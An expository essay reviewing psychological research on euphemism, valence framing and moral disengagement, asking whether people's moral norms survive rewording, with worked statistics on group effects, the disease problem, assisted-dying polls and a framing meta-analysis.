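# Euphemism, framing and moral disengagement: does a person's norm survive rewording?

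## The claim that a norm survives any rewording

A euphemism is a milder term for an act, and a dysphemism is a harsher one. "Enhanced interrogation" and "torture" can name the same act. When an interrogator pours water over a prisoner's covered face, the prisoner suffers just as much under either name. Yet people who condemn torture do not always condemn enhanced interrogation.

On a common view of moral rules, someone who holds that torture is wrong will go on holding it whatever anyone calls the torture. Three lines of psychological research bear on this view. Work on euphemism compares reactions to milder and harsher names for an act. Work on framing effects examines how judgments or choices change with the way options are presented, for instance as lives saved or lives lost. Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people switch off self-condemnation for acts that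 break their own standards, including by using soft language.

### What it means to hold a norm

A norm is a rule about what one ought or ought not to do, such as "do not steal". *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as social rules that govern what members of a community may, must or must not do in a given situation. A norm can guide behaviour without being written down. Some norms look moral in the ordinary sense, because they apply to everyone and forbid needless harm. Others apply only to certain people, and the entry gives rules of dress for men and women as an example.

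Nobody can observe a person's norms directly, so we infer them from three signs. The person endorses the rule, answering yes when asked whether stealing is wrong. She judges cases by it, blaming a clerk who pockets a customer's change. And she acts on it, returning the extra banknote that a cash machine gave her by mistake. A diagram in the *Supplement to The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2025) has similar parts: a store of rules with a capacity for reasoning about them, a motivation to comply, and a motivation to punish. Compliance corresponds to acting on the rule, and punishment roughly to judging others. Endorsement fits less neatly, since a person can presumably store a rule that she could not state.

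The signs that a person holds a norm often conflict. A man may say that stealing is wrong, condemn shoplifters, and take printer paper home from the office. Someone may also judge by a rule he does not endorse. In an interview published in Voorhoeve's *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who began the modern study of framing with Amos Tversky, says that an outside observer can correctly describe the rule behind a person's judgments even though the person would reject that rule on considering it. Researchers therefore keep the measures separate. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton 2014), a philosopher's review of the experiments, leaves out those that asked people only what they would choose or do, on the ground that choosing an action and judging it morally are different tasks. A rewording that changes people's verdicts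 would therefore not necessarily change their conduct or the rule they profess.

### Strict and loose paraphrase

A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning. People disagree about how much has to stay the same, so it helps to grade paraphrases from strict to loose.

The strictest kind of rewording is logical equivalence, where two descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as "90 of the 100 patients survived the operation" and "10 of the 100 patients died". Translation is looser, because a good translation preserves what the sentence asserts, but matching words in two languages seldom have the same associations. A still looser kind describes the same act with a term of different connotation, as when a speaker replaces "stealing" with "keeping". The loosest kind describes the same act but leaves out details. "They questioned him forcefully" is true of an interrogation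 with water and also of one where somebody shouted. A reader who knows only that sentence may picture the shouting, and if he then judges mildly, his judgment is about that milder act.

Many euphemisms belong to both of the looser grades. "Enhanced interrogation" sounds more pleasant than "torture", and it also leaves out what the interrogator did. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the more pleasant wording has to describe the act explicitly under both names.

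The well-known principle at the strict end is invariance, or description invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman set out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). It requires a person to prefer the same option however the choice is described. If she would agree, on reflection, that two descriptions present the same problem, she should choose the same option under both, whether or not she stops to reflect. Tversky and Kahneman thought the principle so basic that theorists of choice mostly assume it without stating it. They also thought that people regularly violate it when the equivalence isn't obvious. They explained that listeners quickly turn a sentence into an abstract proposition and forget, for instance, whether it was active or passive, but that people don't automatically do anything similar with the options they choose between. Instead, people evaluate an outcome as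 it is presented to them, as a gain or as a loss.

Demaree-Cotton makes a parallel claim about morality. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a lever would send it down a side track where it kills one. Demaree-Cotton argues that someone who judges it wrong to pull the lever is committed to the same judgment when she hears the story in a Scottish accent. She is also committed to it when the story speaks of saving the five instead of killing the one, because wording is morally irrelevant. This seems right, at least where only the wording differs. But being committed to a judgment doesn't mean she will make it, because people fail to work out what their views commit them to in ethics, just as they do in arithmetic.

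### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that a norm survives rewording goes further, since it concerns what people in fact do. It comes in three strengths:

1. Universal: a person who holds a norm keeps it under every paraphrase.
2. Recognition: she keeps it under every paraphrase that she recognises as one.
3. Majority: she keeps it under most paraphrases.

One clear counterexample refutes the universal version. The recognition version is harder to refute, because it allows for a person who hears "enhanced interrogation" and does not realise that the phrase covers acts she would call torture. It fails only if she sees both descriptions, accepts that they describe the same thing, and still judges them differently. Whether the majority version holds depends a good deal on which paraphrases one counts. Counting switches between the active and the passive voice would presumably make almost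 any norm appear to survive most rewordings.

Philosophers have come close to stating the claim. According to Demaree-Cotton, Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. That is plausible, but it is one person's belief about an extreme case. Demaree-Cotton defends something like the majority version. Across the framing effects she reviewed, she estimated that a person had, on average, about an 80% chance of making the same judgment under the other frame. Most of her cases vary the order in which people read the scenarios, not the wording, so the figure is weak evidence about rewording in particular. Joshua May holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly, but McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute his estimates in *Do framing effects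 debunk moral beliefs?*. The universal version, which covers all norms and all people, is best treated as an assumption and not attributed to anyone.

The assumption matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Critics fault these models for having norms that follow wording rather than meaning, and usually contrast them with people, whose norms are supposed to follow meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this contrast. It found that when a small edit changed the meaning of a moral scenario, people's ratings moved, but those of the models, including the now dated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, stayed much the same. But a norm also follows wording if it changes when the words change and the meaning does not. If people's norms do this too, the same behavior in a model does not prove that the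 model lacks humanlike norms.

### The argument against the claim

The case against the universal version needs four premises:

1. Rewording an act or a choice changes people's moral judgments of it, or their conduct.
2. The rewordings in question kept the meaning.
3. The people concerned held the relevant norm throughout.
4. If a person holds a norm throughout, and a rewording that keeps the meaning changes how she judges or acts, then her norm depends on form.

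These premises imply that some norms depend on wording, so the claim that every norm survives any rewording is false. Each premise is reasonable but open to question.

Experiments can test whether rewording changes judgment, though one has to decide what counts as a change. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that a frame can alter the strength of a moral intuition without changing the verdict. A person who still condemns the act, but with less conviction, has kept her verdict, but it is less clear whether she has kept her norm intact. Someone who thinks of norms as motives will be inclined to say that it has weakened.

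The premise about meaning is in tension with the premise about change, because the loose paraphrases most likely to change people's judgments are also the ones that can most easily be said to differ in meaning. Even strict equivalence does not settle whether two wordings mean the same thing. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, acknowledge an ongoing debate over whether logically equivalent frames convey the same information to readers.

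The most serious problem is a tension between the last two premises. If holding a norm requires endorsing the rule, judging by it and acting on it, then a person whose judgment flips no longer meets all three conditions, and a critic can say that she no longer held the norm. If endorsing the rule is enough, it is easy to show that she held the norm throughout, but hard to show that the norm depends on form, because the rule she endorses never changed; she only failed to apply it. The argument needs a middle position, which treats a norm as a standing disposition that normally shows itself in judgment and conduct but can fail to operate under some descriptions without disappearing. Bandura's theory is roughly of this kind, since it holds that the standard stays in place while the person stops reproaching herself.

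Defenders of the claim face a similar risk. They can answer any counterexample by saying that a person whose verdict changed with the wording never held the norm. That reply makes the claim true by definition, and it would also mean that far fewer people have norms against stealing than most people assume.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whom Demaree-Cotton was answering, uses much of the same evidence for a different conclusion. He contends that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, and that people are therefore not justified in trusting them without independent support. But a person can hold a norm firmly without being justified in holding it, so whether he is right does not settle whether a norm survives any rewording.

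### From groups to single people

Whether a norm survives rewording is a question about individuals, but most of the evidence comes from between-subjects designs, which show each wording to a different group and compare the groups. Within-subjects designs show both wordings to the same people. Of the 109 articles that McDonald, Graves and colleagues gathered, 86 contributed between-subjects results and only 19 contributed within-subjects results.

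Kahneman, in his conversation with Voorhoeve, argues that the between-subjects method is closer to ordinary life, where people meet problems one at a time. He cites an experiment by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland on compensation for a man shot by a robber in a grocery store. Some respondents read that it was his regular store, others that he had gone there for the first time because his usual one was closed. The median awards differed by $100,000. Kahneman says that anyone who compares the two stories sees that the choice of store is irrelevant and awards the same sum in both. The stories differ in fact as well as wording, but the point about method still applies. Voorhoeve replies that the comparison seems to prevent a mistake, and Kahneman partly agrees.

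Each design therefore suits a different version of the claim. Asking the same people about both wordings is the natural test of the recognition version, because they have a chance to notice that the act is the same. But it may hide an effect of wording that would appear if each person saw only one wording. People also sometimes answer the same question differently on two occasions. A flip rate, the share of cases in which a rewording reverses the verdict, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often verdicts reverse when the wording stays the same.

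Researchers usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d. For two separate groups, d is the difference between their means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Suppose readers of a harsh wording rate an act 5.0 for wrongness on a seven-point scale, readers of a mild wording rate it 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2. Then d = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two groups' ratings still overlap a lot at a medium effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the harsh wording gives a higher rating than a random reader of the mild wording about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

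When the same people see both wordings, d is instead the mean difference between each person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. An average shift of 0.6, the same as before, gives a d of 1.0 if the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6. McDonald, Graves and colleagues warn against comparing the two values of d directly for this reason.

Many studies report choices instead of ratings. In these studies, the difference between two groups does not necessarily equal the share of people who would change their minds, as simple arithmetic shows. Let p be the share who accept an act under wording A, and q the share who accept it under wording B. Assume that each person has a settled answer to each wording. A share a accept the act under both wordings, n under neither, x only under A, and y only under B. The share who switch is x + y.

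Since p = a + x and q = a + y, the difference p − q equals x − y, and x + y cannot be smaller than the gap between x and y. So the share of switchers is at least the difference between p and q. Adding the two equations gives p + q = 2a + (x + y), so the switchers cannot exceed p + q. The same sum for those who reject the act gives 2 − p − q = 2n + (x + y), so they cannot exceed 2 − p − q either. The upper limit is the smaller of the two. Some invented numbers:

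| Accept under A | Accept under B | Difference | Share who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 70 points | 70% to 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 20% to 100% |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0% to 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 5% to 15% |

If 60% of people accept an act under wording A and 40% accept it under wording B, everyone might be switching their answer, because the 60% might accept it only under A and the other 40% only under B. If both shares were 50%, there would be no framing effect to report, but everyone might still be switching.

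The 90% and 20% come from an example Demaree-Cotton invented, and she takes the difference, 70%, as the share of people whose judgment the frame determined. That is correct only if nobody moves against the general trend, which she assumes. Her average of 80% stability is therefore the most that the group differences allow, and the true figure could be a good deal lower. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, similarly object that a difference between groups is not the probability that the frame determined a random person's judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, conclude that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects.

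This uncertainty hardly matters for the universal claim. If p and q differ by more than sampling error, at least one person would switch, and one is enough to refute the claim if the other premises hold. The uncertainty does matter for the majority version. Testing that version requires either the same people's answers to both wordings or verdicts as lopsided as those in the last row, where nearly everyone rejects the act and the limits are close together.

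## Euphemisms and moral judgment

People use euphemisms to make acts sound better, so euphemisms are a natural place to look for norms that change with wording. Whether a term counts as a euphemism or a dysphemism depends on what it is compared with. "Slaughterhouse" is harsher than "meat processing plant", but a butcher might consider it the ordinary name, and an animal-rights campaigner might find it too mild. In *‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021) also count inflated terms for inoffensive things, such as "peace officer" for a police officer, as euphemisms.

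### What a softer term can do

A speaker who replaces a harsh term with a soft one may change how the audience feels about the act, leave out detail, or assert something different. The distinction matters because only rewordings that keep the meaning can count as evidence against the claim that norms survive any rewording.

"He passed away" and "he died" state the same fact in different tones. Pairs that differ only in tone are hard to find for wrongful acts, partly because tone is difficult to measure. A word can have a tone that people miss when they consider it alone. Hauser and Schwarz (2023) discuss one such word, "cause", in *Semantic prosody*. When Warriner and colleagues asked people to rate words from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), "cause" scored 5.13, almost exactly in the middle. Yet in everyday English it tends to come before bad things, such as "problems". If readers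 pick up on this pattern, saying that a reform "caused" changes makes the reform sound worse without asserting that the changes were bad.

A euphemism can also come to sound worse than the term it was meant to improve on. Gernsbacher and colleagues (2016), whose work Farrow and colleagues summarise, found that people viewed someone described as having "special needs" more negatively than someone described as having "a disability".

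"Facilitating payments", a business euphemism for bribes, leaves out detail, so a reader may well think that a company paid for a legitimate service. If she doesn't object, she hasn't relaxed her norm against bribery, because she doesn't know that anyone paid a bribe.

Different political descriptions of the same action often make different claims about it. Walker's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, gives the example of relaxing voter ID requirements and expanding voting by mail. Liberals may call this expanding voting rights, and conservatives may call it reducing election security. Both descriptions make claims about the effects of the change, so someone who believes only one of them has a good reason to judge the change differently under each. A rewording is therefore a clear counterexample to the universal claim only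 if it changes a person's judgment by changing how the description feels, without changing what it asserts.

### Agreeing with an act under two names

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people judge an act more favourably when it is given a more agreeable name. Their four studies had 1,906 participants, all US residents. In *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, Kara-Yakoubian (2021) reports that Walker got the idea from noticing that one ideological side called protesters activists while the other called the same people extremists.

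Participants read short statements about what somebody did, each containing either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. For example, Emily worked either "at a meat processing plant" or "at a slaughterhouse". Other pairs were "neutralizing" and "killing", and "enhanced interrogation" and "torture".

In the first two studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action and how true and how deceptive the statement was, and they judged whether it was, strictly speaking, a lie. They agreed more with an action when they read the agreeable term for it. But they judged the statements largely truthful whichever term was used, and they easily distinguished them from lies.

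In the third study, participants rated a speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. They judged speakers who used either kind of loaded term to describe an action as considerably more moral and trustworthy than speakers who lied about it. In the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*, Walker suggests that people can manipulate an audience this way with less risk than by lying, often without anyone correcting them.

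The ratings of truth don't show that the two wordings meant the same thing to participants. A meat processing plant may pack sausages without slaughtering any animals. If Emily does work at a slaughterhouse, both statements about her are true, but one is more informative.

The fourth study deals with this problem better. Some participants read only the statement, while others also received factual information about the event, and all of them rated their agreement with the action. The gap between the two wordings shrank when participants had the facts, but it did not close. If "enhanced interrogation" sounded acceptable only because it hides what the interrogator did, the gap should have closed, so missing detail seems to explain only part of the effect.

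It isn't clear what causes the remaining effect. Kara-Yakoubian mentions that euphemisms may evoke more positive emotions, or fewer negative ones, in which case the effect would be purely a change of feeling. But no description settles every detail, and readers may have used the label to fill in what the facts left open. They may also have drawn conclusions from the speaker's choice of label. The remaining effect is evidence against the universal claim only to the extent that one can rule out these last two explanations.

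These ratings also don't directly measure norms. Someone who agrees slightly more with "enhanced interrogation" than with "torture" may still think both are wrong. And because the studies compare an agreeable term with a disagreeable one, they don't show whether euphemisms lower people's condemnation or dysphemisms raise it. Which of the two happens doesn't matter for the universal claim, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know which wording shows what people really think.

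Walker's dissertation covers eight experiments with 4,828 participants. As in the earlier studies, knowing more about an action weakened the effect of the label without removing it, but the dissertation appears to include those studies, so this is not independent confirmation. In the newer political experiments, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about an event when each side read about it in its own vocabulary. Both sides also thought speakers who used their own side's vocabulary were more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the event neutrally. That gives people a reason to use loaded terms even with friends who already agree with them.

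### Translating the label back

A listener can often recognize what a euphemism stands for. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review the research on linguistic framing and conclude that framing effects are not inevitable, because we can always reframe an issue for ourselves or others. This suggests that a person who hears "facilitating payment" can easily correct for the wording by thinking "bribe" and then applying her norm against bribery as usual.

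Across the studies in Stanley and Neck's (2025) *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, 3,081 participants judged other people's bribery and fraud under either a euphemistic or a direct label. The euphemisms made the wrongdoing seem less severe and made participants less inclined to punish the wrongdoer. Stanley and Neck attribute the reduced inclination to punish to the drop in perceived severity.

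Stanley and Neck then openly prompted participants to turn the euphemism back into its plain form. This reduced its effect on both severity and punishment but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining effect to participants not adjusting their judgments far enough. Presumably the euphemism creates a mild first impression, and people then move only part of the way towards the judgment they would have made had they read "bribery" from the start.

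This result comes close to refuting the recognition version of the claim, according to which a person keeps her norm under every paraphrase she recognises as one. Participants who had just translated the label presumably knew that both terms named the same act, yet they still judged it more mildly. A defender of the recognition version can reply that some participants may not have fully accepted the translation. If somebody tells you that a "consulting fee" was really a bribe, you may suspect a borderline case because a milder name was available. Also, if different people read each label, as is usual in this research, nobody knowingly gave the same act two verdicts.

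Kreps and Monin (2011), whom Farrow and colleagues cite, propose that people carry idealised templates of moral violations and treat a situation as a moral one when it resembles a template. "Bribe" fits the template for corruption, whereas "facilitating payment" may not. If so, the norm against bribery stays in place, and the wording determines whether the person applies it. This is a plausible account of how euphemisms work on people who don't stop to think. It does less to explain the effect that remains after the euphemism is translated, because by then participants have the word "bribery" in front of them.

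Farrow and colleagues think a weaker emotional reaction is also involved. They cite Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), who found that people judged the acts in the same stories less wrong when they read them in a foreign language, even though those versions contained no euphemisms. Geipel and her colleagues suggested that reading in a foreign language brings social and moral norms to mind less strongly. A euphemism may have a similar effect in one's own language, and naming the act correctly afterwards may not fully restore the emotional reaction.

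### Six kinds of corporate misconduct

The experiment by Farrow and colleagues is especially useful because they published every wording beside the ratings it received, so readers can check how much each euphemism changed. They recruited 680 people through a French platform for paid online tasks and divided them into four groups of 170. Two groups read about six unethical corporate practices, one in plain terms and the other in euphemisms. The remaining two read about six ethical practices, one in plain terms and the other in flattering ones. Participants rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition against an unethical practice or in support of an ethical one.

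These are the results for the unethical practices:

| Plain term and euphemism | Mean rating, plain | Mean rating, euphemism | Shift | Would sign, plain | Would sign, euphemism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "polluted" a river; "discharged effluents" | 1.18 | 1.08 | −0.35 | 84% | 84% |
| "sewage sludge" on farmland; "biosolids" | 2.35 | 3.18 | 0.49 | 48% | 35% |
| "fired" employees; "invited" them to continue their careers elsewhere | 3.52 | 4.71 | 1.15 | 11% | 6% |
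| "bribe"; "soft commission" | 1.56 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 53% | 50% |
| supplier employs "young children"; "young employees under the legal working age" | 1.18 | 1.76 | 0.78 | 80% | 65% |
| "strategic moral harassment"; increased "professional constraints" | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.34 | 81% | 28% |

The shift is the coefficient on the euphemism in an ordered probit model. The model treats each rating as a rough measure of an underlying judgment. It assumes that, after adjustment for age, income, attitudes to the issue and other factors, these judgments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient is how far the euphemism moves that curve, so one can read it much like Cohen's d.

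Five of the six euphemisms made the practice seem less unethical. The sixth, for polluting a river, made the ratings slightly harsher. Perhaps readers thought a company can pollute a river by accident but discharges effluents on purpose. Nearly everyone gave the lowest rating with either wording.

Farrow and colleagues set out to pair euphemisms with plain terms that overlap substantially in meaning, while acknowledging that the overlap is often only partial. The degree of overlap varies widely between their pairs, and the pair that differs most produces by far the largest effect. In the plain version, the company uses moral harassment, the French term for psychological bullying at work, to push employees into resigning so that it won't have to compensate them. In the softer version, the company "had to" increase several constraints, which led several employees to a "voluntary termination".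 This version leaves out the bullying and the motive, and adds that the company had no choice. Someone with a firm norm against bullying ought to judge the softer version more mildly.

The petition results for the same pair fell from 81% to 28%. These percentages imply that between 53% and 91% of people would have answered differently under the other wording. But the two versions describe different conduct, so this is hardly evidence that anyone's norm depends on form.

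Similar doubts apply to most of the other pairs. An employee could decline an invitation to pursue a career elsewhere, but not a layoff. Layoffs were the only unethical practice whose average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale, from mild disapproval to mild approval, but few participants seem to have felt strongly about them to begin with. Many readers probably didn't know that "biosolids" means treated sewage sludge. Readers may picture a fifteen-year-old in a shop when they read "young employees under the legal working age", and somebody much younger when they read "young children".

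Bribery is the best test because only the name of the payment changes. In both versions, the company pays €200,000 to the public officials who award a €5 million contract, in order to get that contract. The softer name made judgments a little milder, raising the average rating from 1.56 to 2.00. The effect size was 0.42, which is between small and medium by the usual convention. On average, participants still condemned the payment, and the share who would sign a petition barely changed. A few participants may have taken "soft commission" to mean some kind of legal fee, in which case the effect of tone was even smaller.

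Some evidence suggests that participants cared about the rules in question. Among those who read about the unethical practices, 83% rated corruption as important, 91% child labour and 92% moral harassment. People who considered an issue important generally judged the practice more harshly, but the euphemisms still had their effects after controlling for this.

The flattering descriptions of ethical practices shifted judgments by between 0.22 and 0.86. Average ratings for the plain descriptions were already above 5, so they had little room to rise. Many of the flattering descriptions also added facts. A company that "did not pay" a bribe became one that gave up a very advantageous contract by refusing to pay, which is more admirable. The largest shift was for a company that does not spread sewage sludge on farmland. The flattering version says it goes "beyond regulations" by refraining from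 "contaminating" the land, which adds information about the law and uses a dysphemism for spreading sludge. The average rating rose from 5.36 to 6.37, and the share willing to sign a petition in support rose from 40% to 61%.

Farrow and colleagues predicted that euphemisms would matter more for unethical practices than for ethical ones. This held for the economic and social practices but not for the environmental ones. Some of the wordings alter the facts more than others, so I wouldn't read much into the comparison, and neither do Farrow and colleagues.

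The researchers had also expected euphemisms to fail with people who think companies are hypocritical. But for 11 of the 12 practices, this distrust did not significantly change the effect of the wording, so general suspicion of companies seems to offer little protection against their euphemisms. The exception was the refusal to bribe, where the flattering version impressed distrustful readers less.

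All these experiments measured judgments of other people's acts, and most of the acts were fictional, so participants were not personally affected by them. The experiments therefore don't show how people excuse their own acts, or whether a label changes what people do when money is at stake. Walker acknowledges another limitation of his studies: participants knew nothing about the speaker's biases or interests, whereas people often know these things in real life.

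### Polls on assisted dying

In 2005, the polling company Gallup asked Americans about assisted dying in two ways. It asked 516 people whether the law should allow doctors to end the life of a patient with an incurable disease "by some painless means" if the patient and his family request it, and 75% said yes. It asked another 489 people whether doctors should be allowed to help a patient in the same condition commit suicide, and 58% said yes. The 17-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the scale of the French experiment, it corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.47, close to the one for "soft commission". Between 17% and 67% of people would have answered the two questions differently.

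At the time, Gallup said the difference apparently came from the word "suicide". But the questions also differ in other ways, as Gallup (2013) later pointed out. Only the question without "suicide" mentions the family and promises painless means. Catholic World Report's *American support for euthanasia based on ‘false dichotomy,’ Catholic researcher says* (2024) raises a related objection to the debate, that people do not have to choose between a painful death and a painless one. The phrase "painless means" may well encourage respondents to imagine that choice.

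The two questions also concern different acts. In euthanasia the doctor ends the patient's life, while in assisted suicide the patient does so with the doctor's help. People might accept assisted suicide more readily because the patient stays in control. If so, the lower support for it would suggest that the word "suicide" reduces approval. But nobody can tell from these polls by how much, since the mention of the family and of painless means may also explain part of the difference.

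The word "suicide" has bad connotations. In Gallup's 2013 poll of 1,535 adults, 16% said that suicide was morally acceptable, but 45% said that doctor-assisted suicide was. So many people who condemn suicide do not condemn everything called suicide. They seem to consider the circumstances as well as the word.

The difference between the two questions has changed over time. Yi reports in *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia* that 71% of Gallup's respondents in 2024 favoured allowing doctors to end a patient's life by painless means, while 66% favoured allowing them to assist a patient's suicide. The difference was 5 points, or a shift of about 0.14. According to Gallup, support under the "suicide" wording ranged from 51% to 68% between 1996 and the mid-2010s. Perhaps the word lost some of its force as assisted dying became more familiar. In both 2005 and 2024, a majority favoured legalisation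 under either wording.

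## Logically equivalent descriptions and moral judgment

Most euphemisms leave something out or suggest something extra, so anyone who thinks norms survive rewording can attribute a change in judgment to a difference in meaning. That explanation is harder to defend when each description logically implies the other. Experiments on valence framing try to meet this stricter standard by describing the same outcome in terms of its good side or its bad side. The best known concerns an epidemic.

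### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes as numbers of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them as numbers of deaths.

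| | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Programme A: 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | Programme C: 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% |
| Gamble | Programme B: 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is. Chosen by 28% | Programme D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do. Chosen by 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same, because each gives a one-in-three chance that everybody lives and a two-in-three chance that everybody dies. A student who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D, however she feels about taking risks. The numbers are the same in both descriptions, but some psychologists dispute that "saved" and "die" convey the same information here.

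Support for the sure option fell by 50 points when the description changed. By the arithmetic for group comparisons, between 50% and 94% of people would have answered differently under the other description. The lower bound is much higher than in any of the polls on assisted dying. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among students.

They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a neutral starting point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The wording sets the starting point. Readers who see "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while readers who see "die" tend to start from no deaths and count the dead as losses.

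To see how this reverses the choice, suppose that the value of saving lives is the square root of the number saved. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the sure option wins. Now suppose that the badness of deaths is also the square root of their number. The certain death of 400 counts as a loss of 20, but a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of only 16.3, so the gamble wins. Tversky and Kahneman add that people underweight moderate and high probabilities. This makes a one-in-three chance of saving everyone less attractive and a two-in-three chance of losing everyone less frightening.

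The disease problem is strong evidence that people violate description invariance. It is weaker evidence about norms, because it isn't obvious which norm is involved. "Save as many lives as you can" doesn't favour either programme, since a one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average, as many as the sure option. "Don't gamble with lives" would favour the sure option under both descriptions, but nothing indicates that the 72% who chose A held such a rule. Perhaps the students' norms didn't favour either programme, and the wording determined their choice.

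A version of the trolley problem involves a more familiar norm, the prohibition on killing. Demaree-Cotton reports that in an experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), people agreed more readily to divert the trolley when the question mentioned saving the five workmen than when it mentioned killing the one man on the side track. Everyone knew that five would live and one would die. The prohibition is relevant to this case, and the word "killing" apparently made people give it more weight.

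Other researchers have repeated the disease problem many times. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues included it among 13 psychological effects they tested on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. They dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease and named the participants' own country instead of the United States. The framing effect was one of the ten that replicated consistently. The size of the effects generally differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between American and other samples.

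Two of the effects that failed to replicate concerned priming, the supposed influence of subtle cues on people's attitudes. The cues were an American flag in a photograph and a faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, observes that psychologists once treated both priming and framing as evidence that barely noticeable factors easily change people's judgments. A series of priming studies have since failed to replicate, whereas framing research still looks solid. Psychology's replication crisis therefore gives little reason to dismiss framing effects as a whole, although it does give some reason to doubt their published size.

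### How large the effect is on average

The largest survey of valence framing in moral judgment is a 2021 meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. McDonald and colleagues started with 3,613 articles from three databases and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The scenarios had to concern a recognisably moral matter, such as killing, stealing, lying or unfair treatment, and the expected outcome had to be the same under both descriptions.

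In experiments that showed each wording to different people, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). If half of all readers approve of an act under the less favourable description, and attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of this size raises approval to about 69% under the more favourable one. Between 19% and 81% of people would then give a different answer if the wording changed.

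The true effect varies considerably around the average. McDonald and colleagues estimate its variance across experiments at about 0.10, a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so an experiment with a true effect of 0.2 or 0.8 would not be unusual. The effect was similar for students (0.52) and other participants (0.46), and almost exactly the same online as in person. It was 0.51 in scenarios about life and death and 0.43 in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

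But the choice of scenario did matter. The original disease problem produced an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for everything else. Of the 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from close variants that changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe, and only 36 from other kinds of scenario. The variants averaged 0.53, so the other 36 must have averaged roughly 0.28 for the two groups together to average 0.46. This calculation is rough because the meta-analysis gives more weight to precise results, but it suggests that the headline figure of 0.50 mostly describes choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, and that the effect on other moral questions may be a good deal smaller.

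Some of these experiments may not have measured moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues say they excluded studies that asked people only to choose or to state a preference, but the disease problem asks people which programme they favour, which sounds like a preference. They count a medical decision made for somebody else as a moral judgment, and presumably included the disease problem for a similar reason. A person who picks a programme for 600 strangers is making a morally serious choice, but she hasn't said that the other programme would be wrong.

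Publication bias is another concern, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't, which tends to make the published average too high. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, so without bias they should fall about equally above and below the average. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies with weak effects were largely missing. They also found a suspicious cluster of results along the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and suggest that journals' choices or researchers' adjustments to their own analyses may have produced it.

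They corrected for this with trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing results until the scatter is symmetrical. It added 93 results and reduced the average to 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. An effect of that size raises approval from 50% to only about 59%. The correction may be too strong or too weak, since it assumes that missing studies explain the whole asymmetry. Small studies might find larger effects for other reasons, such as researchers with few participants choosing the scenarios most likely to work. I trust the existence of the effect more than either estimate of its size. Klein and colleagues reported their failures as well as their successes, and the framing effect still appeared.

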